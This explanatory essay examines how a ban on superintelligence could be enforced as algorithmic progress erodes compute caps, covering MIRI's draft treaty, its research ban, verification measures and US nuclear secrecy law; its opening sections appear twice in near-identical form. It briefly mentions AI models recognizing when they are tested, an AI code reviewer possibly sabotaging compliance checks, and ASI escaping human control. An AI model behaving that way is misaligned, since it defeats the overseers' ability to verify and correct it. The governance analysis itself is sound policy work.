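# How a ban on superintelligence could be enforced once limits on computing power no longer work

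## Why a limit on computing power stops working

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some researchers want governments to ban its development until someone can show how to build it safely, because they think it could escape human control and cause human extinction. Most proposals for a ban would limit how much computing power anyone may use to make an AI system, and inspectors would monitor the chips that supply it. But researchers keep finding ways to make equally capable systems with less computing power, so each year developers can build more capable systems without exceeding a fixed limit. A ban meant to last for decades would also need other measures.

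A modern AI system consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers by running text or other data through the system until its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished system. Compute is the computing power used for either one, and it is counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

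### Why a ban would start with chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft treaty. MIRI is a group in Berkeley, California, that wants a halt to ASI development. The treaty defines ASI as an AI so far above human performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but this definition is of little use to an inspector. The drafters say they would rather limit AI systems by what the systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training, so they use compute as a proxy.

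Computing power is convenient to limit because chips are expensive physical objects that come from few places. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A small number of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, a handful of suppliers provide the key parts and machines, and most of the world's AI computing capacity sits in relatively few large data centers. A finished model is much harder to control, because it runs on a few chips and anyone who has the file can copy it. The drafters therefore want to prevent dangerous training.

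Their treaty contains a compute cap, meaning a legal limit on the compute used in training or on the chips that anyone may hold unmonitored. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs need neither. Further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect must stay below 10^23 FLOP.

A matching limit on hardware requires any connected group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents to be kept at a declared, monitored site. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2023 to 2025 that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many.

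The drafters call these numbers guesses, and other proposals set different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists one that would ban training above 10^25 FLOP and two that would set the limit at 10^27, a thousand times higher than MIRI's.

The hardware limit is meant to make cheating slow, and it appears to work when it first takes effect. Suppose someone hides 16 H100s, just within the unmonitored allowance, and runs them at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, or 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then take about 156 million seconds, or five years. Few people would attempt a run that long, and a lot could go wrong before it finished.

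### How the cap erodes

Scher and colleagues themselves say that steady improvement in methods, sudden jumps, and new kinds of AI that need little compute to begin with would make a limit on computing power ineffective.

The steady part is called algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lets less compute produce an equally capable system. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard estimate. It fitted a formula to some 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, relating each model's error on standard texts to its size, amount of training data and date. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is about a threefold fall each year, the figure the treaty drafters used.

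Several newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining 38 different tests. They modeled capability as

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same C falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). They measured Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives about six. The weak point is k, which they could only estimate from three families of Meta's Llama models. Depending on the family, the answer runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50.

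MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a more direct method. For each level of test score, it found the least compute that any model had used to reach that level, then measured how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. I would not rely on either number, because the estimates for single score levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year.

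## Why a limit on computing power stops working

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some researchers want governments to ban it until someone can show how to build it safely, because they think it could escape human control and cause human extinction. Most proposed bans would limit how much computing power anyone may use to make an AI system, and inspectors would monitor the chips that supply it. But researchers keep finding ways to make equally capable systems with less computing power, so a fixed limit allows more capable systems each year. A ban meant to last for decades would also need other measures.

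A modern AI system is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers by running text or other data through the system until its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished system. Compute is the computing power used for either one, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

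### Why a ban would start with chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. Its writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that wants a halt to ASI development. The treaty legally defines ASI as an AI so far above human performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but an inspector would find this definition hard to apply. The writers say they would rather limit AI systems by what the systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training, so they use compute as a proxy.

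Computing power is convenient to limit because chips are expensive physical objects that come from few places. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A small number of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, a handful of suppliers provide the key parts and machines, and most of the world's AI computing capacity sits in relatively few large data centers. The finished model is much harder to control, since it runs on a few chips and anyone who has the file can copy it, so the drafters want to stop dangerous training before it happens.

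Their treaty contains a compute cap, a legal limit on the compute used in training or on the chips that anyone may hold unmonitored. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Further training of models that exist when the treaty takes effect must stay below 10^23 FLOP.

A matching limit on hardware requires any connected group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity to be kept in a declared, monitored site. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of 2023 to 2025 that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many.

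The drafters call these numbers guesses, and other proposals set different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists one that would ban training above 10^25 FLOP and two that would set the limit at 10^27, a thousand times MIRI's.

The hardware limit is meant to make cheating slow. Suppose someone hides 16 H100s, just within the unmonitored allowance, and runs them at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, or 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 156 million seconds, or five years, so the cap looks effective when it first takes effect.

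### How the cap erodes

Scher and colleagues themselves name three things that would make a limit on computing power ineffective: steady improvement in methods, sudden jumps in methods, and new kinds of AI that need little compute from the start.

The steady part is called algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lets less compute produce an equally capable system. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard estimate. It fitted a formula to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, relating each model's error on standard texts to its size, amount of training data and date. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The treaty drafters used the equivalent yearly figure, which is about a threefold fall.

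Several newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining 38 different tests. They modeled capability as

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same C falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). They measured Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives about six. The weak point is k, which they could only estimate from three families of Meta's Llama models. Depending on the family, the answer runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50.

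MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured progress more directly. For each level of test score, it found the least compute that any model had used to reach it, then calculated how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Neither number is very reliable, because results for single score levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. A critic made this point in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, but agreed that threefold was too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 estimate, also gives a higher figure. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and guesses tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

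Not everyone has raised their estimate of algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reconstructed past progress from their own experiments and estimated it at about 2.1-fold a year. In a quick post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a self-described non-expert doubts that progress has followed a steady exponential at all.

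Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Those enforcing a ban have to worry about catch-up, meaning how soon someone with few chips can repeat what someone else once did with many. Catch-up seems to run faster than threefold, but part of that speed comes from training small models on the outputs of large ones. A working ban would prevent new large models, so a hidden project could use this shortcut only to reach the level of existing models. Beyond that level, the very high estimates probably overstate the danger.

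Sudden jumps are harder to plan for. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. A more recent example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) compared OpenAI's o1 with its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, and found a gain on science and mathematics tests equivalent to using roughly ten times more training compute. The actual increase in training compute was probably under 20 percent. Data from Anthropic's Claude models suggested that about half of such gains came from longer thinking when the model was used, which a limit on training doesn't count.

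Nobody can estimate how quickly kinds of AI that need little compute might be developed. The drafters concede that their treaty would fail if one of them worked.

Hardware matters less here than one might expect, because the draft treaty limits computing capacity rather than spending. Better chips make 16 H100-equivalents cheaper but don't raise what they can do. Compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), or 1.5 according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). After three more years at these rates, the $500,000 cluster would cost between about $150,000 and $230,000.

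The table shows how long the hidden cluster's 16 chips would need, three years into the treaty, to reach the capability that took 10^24 FLOP when the treaty began.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate from | Compute needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.1 × 10^23 | 195 days |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days |
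| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 8 days |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, 2026 | 10^21 | 2 days |

Even at the old threefold rate, a run that would have taken five years takes 67 days. At the sixfold or tenfold rate, the computing needed for the run also drops below 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the treaty requires no approval or monitoring. At the threefold rate, dropping below that level takes a little over four years.

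The treaty's technical body could respond by tightening the limits. For the hidden run to still take five years despite threefold annual progress, the body would have to cut the allowance from 16 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and about 0.6 of an H100 after three. Barnett thinks this approach stops working once one consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

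### How much compute the research needs

This argument assumes that methods keep improving under the ban. If finding better methods also took thousands of chips, the cap would slow that research and stay effective for longer.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates, from the original papers, how much compute it took to develop 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than 8 H100s. The transformer's inventors trained every model in their paper on one machine less than a tenth as fast as a single H100, and the 16-chip cluster could run all their experiments in under two hours. Other innovations need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

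Published papers leave out failed experiments, and Barnett's catalog leaves out closed laboratories' unpublished work, so researchers used more compute than the catalog shows. The compute needed for an innovation is also growing by a factor of 2 to 2.5 each year. Barnett projects that the median innovation would take around 1,000 H100s by 2028, though the trend comes from a period when researchers had plenty of chips.

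Gundlach and colleagues give more reason for hope, because they found much smaller efficiency gains at small scales. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, the older design, and compared the compute each needed to reach the same error. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one that took more compute. Extending the curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, compared with under 100-fold at small scales. Two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale: the move to transformers, and a correction in how developers divide compute between model size and training data.

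If that is right, the most valuable ideas can look unremarkable in a small test, and researchers without large clusters may never notice them. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. But their largest models had only about 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate very far to reach their headline figure, and they did not study reasoning models.

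The two papers have different implications for detection. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers a group of 8 H100s effectively undetectable because he knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster. Barnett's evidence therefore suggests that much useful research could go undetected, while Gundlach's suggests that anyone who wants to know whether an idea works at scale must gather more chips, which makes them easier to find.

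The draft treaty's own numbers weaken the reassuring reading. The 16 hidden chips would take about 24 days to complete a run at the 2023 scale that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to. Their owner could complete about fifteen such runs a year, so research would be slow but not impossible. Researchers would also adapt. Barnett expects scarcity to push them toward ideas that take little compute to develop and suit small systems, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) predicts the same under a long-term limit on compute.

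A cap on computing power probably does slow AI progress, most of all at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes frontier advances mainly to more training compute, which a cap restricts. But it also reports that the compute needed for more modest capabilities fell by as much as 8,000-fold over the period it covers, so a cap stops working for those capabilities first and for more advanced ones later.

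To stop superintelligence once limits on computing power no longer work, a government would have to control something other than chips. It could restrict ideas, as the MIRI draft does by banning some AI research, or the fairly small number of people able to come up with them. It could also control data. In small experiments, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared improvements in model design since 2019 with improvements in training text, and found that the text accounted for most of the gain. Or the law could forbid the capability itself, whatever hardware produced it, but nobody can reliably tell before training what a system will be able to do. The drafters chose to limit compute because of that problem.

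## A draft treaty that bans AI research, and how compliance would be checked

The MIRI draft treaty would deal with better training methods by making some AI research illegal. Article VIII defines the forbidden research, and Article IX covers how governments would enforce the ban and check one another's compliance. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but say they see no other way to prevent superintelligence.

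Their three reasons are the three threats to the compute cap: steady progress, sudden jumps and new kinds of AI that need little compute. Sudden jumps especially worry them because they could come with little warning, whereas steady progress would give the treaty's staff time to notice the danger. The drafters also think large improvements remain to be found, because people learn from far less data than AI models do.

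### What the treaty would forbid

Article VIII restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capability toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute it needs
- ways of spreading training across many sites so that ASI could emerge outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed to get around the compute thresholds
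- advances in making AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The ban covers chip research because inspectors rely on chips being hard to make and using a lot of electricity. A new manufacturing method could produce chips that nobody tracks. A data center with more efficient chips would draw less power, so it would be easier to hide.

A division of the treaty's technical body would sort all this research into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research, which would have to stop. No member country could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research, or supply tools or chips for it. The list is long so that it covers work spread over several countries, such as when a company in one country employs someone in a second who operates chips in a third.

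Work on specific applications would stay legal. The article encourages AI research in medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modeling and similar fields, provided it doesn't advance general abilities.

The same division would interpret the boundary and move it as AI changes. Every member country would have a representative on it, but the United States and China, the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, could each veto a change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could move the boundary immediately for thirty days, after which the council would have to approve the change. Some power like this seems necessary because one paper can transform the field, but it could also make a legal project illegal overnight.

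An earlier version of the text, *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, was much broader. It covered any improvement in the methods behind leading models that would make them more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use, as well as all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning. The November 2025 text allows more of the harmless research, but it may also allow the steady progress that is the first reason for having a ban. If eleven new methods each reduce the compute needed by 10 percent, together they reduce it more than threefold, which is a full year's progress by the older estimate. Few people would call any one of the eleven dramatic. The drafters' notes say that the ban must cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train, but the article as written does not cover all of it.

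### A medical model as a test case

Suppose a company's engineers are building a model that reads medical scans and find a training method that halves the compute they need. The project is legal, and the treaty encourages it. Then someone notices that the method also works on ordinary text, so it would halve the compute needed to train a general-purpose model.

Article VIII has two plausible readings here. On the first, the engineers' method looks legal, because the list covers methods "for training general-purpose AI systems" and they designed theirs for scans. On the second, the method could be banned, because the article's opening sentence concerns what the research would lead to, and reducing the compute needed for general training brings ASI closer. The second reading fits the treaty's purpose better, but somebody still has to decide whether halving the compute is dramatic. On the older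 estimate, a halving equals about eight months of ordinary progress.

If the technical body bans the method, the company cannot publish or teach it. Article IX requires each country to set up a secure way to contain such accidental discoveries and report them to the technical body. But the article offers no reward for reporting, so the company would be giving up a valuable method out of duty or fear of punishment.

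Whether the company could keep using the method privately depends partly on the size of its training runs. Above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors may approve only methods on a list that the technical body maintains. The company would need to get its method added, and if the list is public, every other developer would learn that the method works. The technical body can exempt medical projects from the compute limits, but a separate clause still requires large runs to use methods on the approved list. Below 10^22 FLOP, the treaty doesn't require inspection of the code.

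Reviewing the project before it started would not have helped, because nobody knew what the engineers would find. Aaron Scher, who helped draft the treaty, acknowledges this difficulty in his 2026 paper on checking compliance. He leaves open which research a treaty should ban, so the paper does not settle the medical case either.

### Who might break the ban

Article IX requires each country to assign an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, explain the rules to them and punish violations. Each country sets its own penalties, which must be proportionate and strong enough to deter. A footnote suggests that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity.

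To let countries check each other's compliance, the article proposes interviewing researchers, placing auditors inside high-risk organizations, and monitoring where people with relevant skills work. The earlier version, Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It*, also called for monitoring these people's whereabouts, but the later text dropped this.

Scher examines the checks in more detail and considers three kinds of violator. One is a government with good security that runs a secret project in hidden data centers. Another is an established AI company, which has great technical skill but generally obeys the law and has a known address. The third is a rogue academic or small group, perhaps with ideological motives, who would probably make slow progress unless they found a new kind of AI.

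Scher's catalog has 28 measures in four groups. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve apply to organizations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five are for checking how declared chips are used, and three are for keeping dangerous tools and knowledge from spreading. Five of the 28 discourage or prevent violations without collecting evidence of them, so they are not verification in the usual sense. Scher ranks the measures within each group by informally weighing their benefits against their drawbacks. The main evidence for most of them is that governments or companies do something similar in another field.

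### Looking for secret projects

Whistleblowers come first among the ways to detect secret projects. People working on such a project may fear ASI, and they can report from places that foreign intelligence agencies struggle to see into, such as military facilities. The draft treaty would give them confidential ways to report and cancel any secrecy agreement that would prevent it. Member countries would also have to offer them and their families asylum and safe travel.

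Scher would add strong incentives for whistleblowers where possible. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial violations 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The treaty drafters are warier of rewards, because governments may see them as paying citizens to betray their country. The commission's rewards also depend on penalties, and a government caught running a secret laboratory is unlikely to pay a fine, so treaty members would probably have to fund the rewards themselves. Whistleblowing also works poorly against a small group whose members all believe in what they are doing.

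Intelligence agencies would look for the same projects from outside. If they already suspect a company or researcher, they can monitor communications and check financial records for hiring or chip rentals. Finding a project that nobody suspects is much harder. AI research needs nothing physically conspicuous except chips and data centers, and it doesn't need many chips, so Scher expects such projects to be harder to detect than past secret weapons programs. People who defy the ban openly would be easier to find, since some of them would publish results or organize events.

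Inspectors could also interview researchers about their work since the ban began. An official from the researcher's own country might sit in to prevent mistreatment, but if that country runs the secret project, the researcher would have to reveal it in front of a government official. Polygraphs would not solve this, because scientists have not established that they work for screening, even though the CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all personnel. Scher would use a weak polygraph result only as a reason to investigate further.

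A search can produce much stronger evidence than an interview. Researchers usually write down their ideas and experiments, so inspectors with a warrant to search files and computers have a fair chance of finding a record. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve such warrants. But inspectors need some suspicion before they can seek a warrant, and the host country has to let them in.

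The draft treaty's own inspections have a serious gap. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council, and it may face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the council has to agree unanimously, and its first two members are the United States and China, the two countries best able to run a secret ASI project. Either could block an inspection of itself.

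### Checking known laboratories

Companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek would be easier to inspect. They could keep offering their existing models but would have to stop frontier research. Scher ranks automated code review first among the measures for checking these companies. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would not need to see trade secrets.

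An AI reviewer could notice an unfamiliar training algorithm, but only in the material it receives. Inspectors would need proof that every required review took place. The AI would also have to be skilled and hard to trick, and inspectors would need to know that it wasn't sabotaging the checks.

Resident auditors could catch some of what software misses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the draft treaty would similarly place auditors in selected AI organizations. They could question staff and compare what a team says with what it does. But they could not read everything, and they would find it harder to spot a new idea than inspectors do to spot a change to a reactor.

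Review before publication would catch the medical company's training method if the company tried to publish it, and stop it from spreading. But the review would happen after the discovery, and it would miss anything researchers kept to themselves. It would also change habits in computer science, where some researchers put their code online as they work.

Another check is to test the AI models themselves. If compute and methods both stay frozen, models should stop improving, so an unexplained improvement suggests that someone has broken the rules. Scher treats such an improvement only as grounds for further investigation. Testing can also miss violations, because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and nobody can test a model whose existence is secret.

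### Checking monitored chips

The most useful check on chips would be to look for unknown methods in large training runs. A secret group might do its research on a small hidden cluster, but it might then want a much larger one to train a full model, and inspectors would probably know about the largest clusters. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve any run above 10^22 FLOP and confirm that its code uses only listed methods. An unknown method would be evidence of restricted research even if nobody had found the researchers.

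This check cannot detect a project that does both its research and its final training on hidden chips. As methods improve, more training can be done on a small cluster, so both the check and the compute cap become less effective.

Monitored chips could also run AI systems that do restricted research. To detect this, classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, could scan what users ask a model and what it produces. AI companies already use classifiers to detect other forbidden uses. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so Scher thinks scanning would give high confidence in compliance only if it covered virtually all relevant clusters.

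The last group of measures would keep dangerous tools from spreading. Scher's first choice is to stop anyone from building AI that can do AI research. A treaty might limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require models to score low on tests of research skill. However, nobody can yet determine the upper limit of what a model can do, and AI systems already do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. If a treaty comes too late to prevent AI that can do AI research, governments would have to stop it from spreading, and Scher doubts that company security would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

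### How much research would continue

Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law, the work would carry a stigma and possibly a prison sentence, and investors would leave. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, more confidently estimates that a ban on publishing clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations, and would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies.

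Neither number comes from data. Scher calls his own estimate speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. He cites general research on deterrence, but no study of what happened to a research field after a government banned it.

The range still greatly affects how long a compute cap could last. Suppose progress slowed in exact proportion to effort. At 10 percent of the earlier effort, methods would take ten years to improve as much as they now do in one, and at 1 percent, a century. Three years into the treaty, with effort at 10 percent, the hidden 16-chip cluster would still need about three and a half years for its run, instead of the 67 days it would need if progress had not slowed. It would take thirty years under the treaty for the time to fall to 67 days.

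That is probably too hopeful. Researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work, so cutting their effort by 90 percent may reduce progress by less than 90 percent. A government running a secret project would also recruit some of its best scientists, who contribute more than the average researcher. And the number of people willing to break the law matters much less once AI systems can do the research.

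### Hidden data centers

Scher worries most about a data center that inspectors don't know about. A secret project could use one to test ideas and to run AI systems that come up with the ideas and write the code. For now, most AI research needs both human experts and chips. There are probably tens of thousands of these experts at most, so governments could plausibly keep track of them. Once AI systems can do the research alone, a project will need only chips.

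AI systems are also very easy to copy, and the smaller ones run on consumer hardware. One advantage, according to Scher, is that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely.

A small cluster can be enough for useful research. The treaty's limit of 16 H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, according to MIRI's *Summary*. The drafters expect intelligence agencies to notice a large project with many researchers and chips. They are less sure about a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary hardware, which is one of the three dangers that led them to propose a research ban. The ban is therefore harder to verify for research that the compute cap doesn't affect than for research the cap already slows.

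In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before MIRI published the November draft, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban "one of our big question marks". He described the plan as trying many methods and hoping they work. He also worried that the United States and China might each set some chips aside before inspectors arrived, then start secret projects with their top scientists.

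Scher's 2026 paper goes into more detail, but he is still uncertain how easily countries could verify the ban and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. Whistleblower programs, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could start soon, while most checks on chip use need a lot of research first.

### Scientific freedom and political abuse

Many people would object to a research ban even if it worked well. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, has long opposed government limits on publishing unclassified software. In the 1990s it helped establish the principle that computer code is speech under the First Amendment, and it now applies that principle to export controls on AI models. A ban on publishing training methods would face the same objection. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) also finds that the US Constitution significantly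 limits how the government can regulate AI.

In his talk, Scher replied that governments already forbid some research, such as the development of biological weapons, and that a ban on AI research is "only a little crazy". The treaty drafters hope their ban would do negligible damage outside AI, though they accept that it may have to be fairly broad within AI. The medical example makes that hope look optimistic, because a hospital could lose a better tool if the method behind it has general uses. A ban could also slow AI safety research, which the pause is meant to allow time for, because some of that research involves experiments on capable new models.

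Governments could also use these powers against people who have nothing to do with ASI. Scher warns of political repression, excessive surveillance, leaks of sensitive information and the suppression of legitimate research. He thinks whistleblower programs carry little of this risk, while some other measures would need extreme care.

Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse the tracking of researchers and the monitoring of training, but their main reply is that the present course is worse. Without a ban, they expect a private company to build ASI, perhaps with government help, leaving between one and ten people in control of it. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They also argue that shared international control, narrow powers and transparency would reduce the risk of misuse.

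The main reply assumes that somebody could control an ASI, which the drafters doubt. If they are right that uncontrolled ASI would probably kill everyone, even a badly abused ban would do less harm. But if ASI is still decades away, governments would hold these powers long before the danger that justifies them exists. The proposed safeguards are also weak where abuse is most likely. Article IX leaves punishment to each country's own agency and assigns no outside body to check how a government treats its researchers.

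## Nuclear weapons secrecy in the United States

The closest precedent for a ban on publishing AI methods is the American law on nuclear weapons, which since 1946 has made a whole field of knowledge secret by default. The law applies even to people who have never worked for the government or seen a classified document.

### Physicists stop publishing

Scientists started nuclear secrecy themselves. After German chemists split the uranium atom at the end of 1938, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to hold back papers that might help Germany build a bomb. World History Encyclopedia's review of *Restricted Data*, a book by the historian Alex Wellerstein, calls the effort "quixotic". At first it failed, because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway. From 1940, American physicists and journals did cooperate. According to Bernstein's *Secrets*,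 the University of California team that discovered plutonium sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*, and the details stayed out of print until after the war. By then the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the bomb, had replaced the voluntary scheme. The project strictly compartmentalized information, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, another review of Wellerstein's book.

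The lack of published nuclear research gave the Soviets a clue that the West was building a bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, by then an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's profile of Flerov, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one too. Flerov had earlier helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, and nobody in America responded to the finding. JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of the head of the Soviet project, as later saying that the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way.

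Flerov was right, but his letter was only one of several warnings. Stalin started a small weapons program in late 1942 or early 1943, and an archival summary of a letter by the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, attributes the decision to pressure from several scientists and to intelligence reports.

A publicly announced ban on AI research would avoid part of this problem, since everyone would know why journals had stopped publishing such work. But a censor who blocked a paper would still be telling its author that the idea is important.

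### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called Restricted Data, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept it. The 1954 act defines the category as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has removed from the category.

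Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone creates it until an official decides otherwise, so lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". With other kinds of secrets, an official first has to decide that a document needs protection. James Goodale pointed out in *‘Born Classified’* (1979) that under the "born classified" theory, information only has to fit the definition of Restricted Data, and the government doesn't have to show that anyone ever classified it or that it leaked from a government office.

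The government can therefore classify an idea that a private person worked out alone. It last did so in 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which has long tracked government secrecy and calls the policy "constitutionally questionable".

The penalties depend on the person's state of mind. Someone who discloses Restricted Data intending to harm the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life. Someone who has reason to believe the disclosure will do either can get up to ten years. The 1946 act allowed a death sentence in the worst cases.

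Because the definition was so broad, honest scientists in the early years often could not tell what they were allowed to publish or even discuss. Critics urged the government to list the kinds of data that were safe to release. The 1954 act helped by letting the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear program, declassify whole categories of data at once.

Officials later made a further exception for most new methods of separating isotopes, the step that produces bomb-grade uranium. Researchers may work on such a method openly until it shows reasonable potential for separating useful amounts of material. A similar rule for AI would let the medical-imaging company in the earlier example work openly until its training method looked dangerous, but by then the company might already have told others about the method.

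### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers every field of technology, including cryptography. If a patent application contains information that could damage national security, the government can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the information secret. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this power extends to private inventions the government neither owns nor controls. Some orders mainly prevent export, while others require the inventor to handle the application like a classified document, according to the Federal Register (2025). An order lasts one year, but the government can renew it indefinitely.

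The latest official count, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, is 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and rescinded 40. The Navy and Air Force requested most of the new ones. Few orders applied to independent inventors, with 25 such cases in 2023 and none in 2024. *Your patent sucks*, a talk on the subject, gives a later total of 6,543.

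Patent secrecy orders depend on inventors telling the government what they have found, which they do because they want a patent. A company that keeps a training method as a trade secret never files an application, and neither does an academic who posts a paper online the day it is finished. The orders would therefore miss much of the research that a ban on AI methods is meant to stop.

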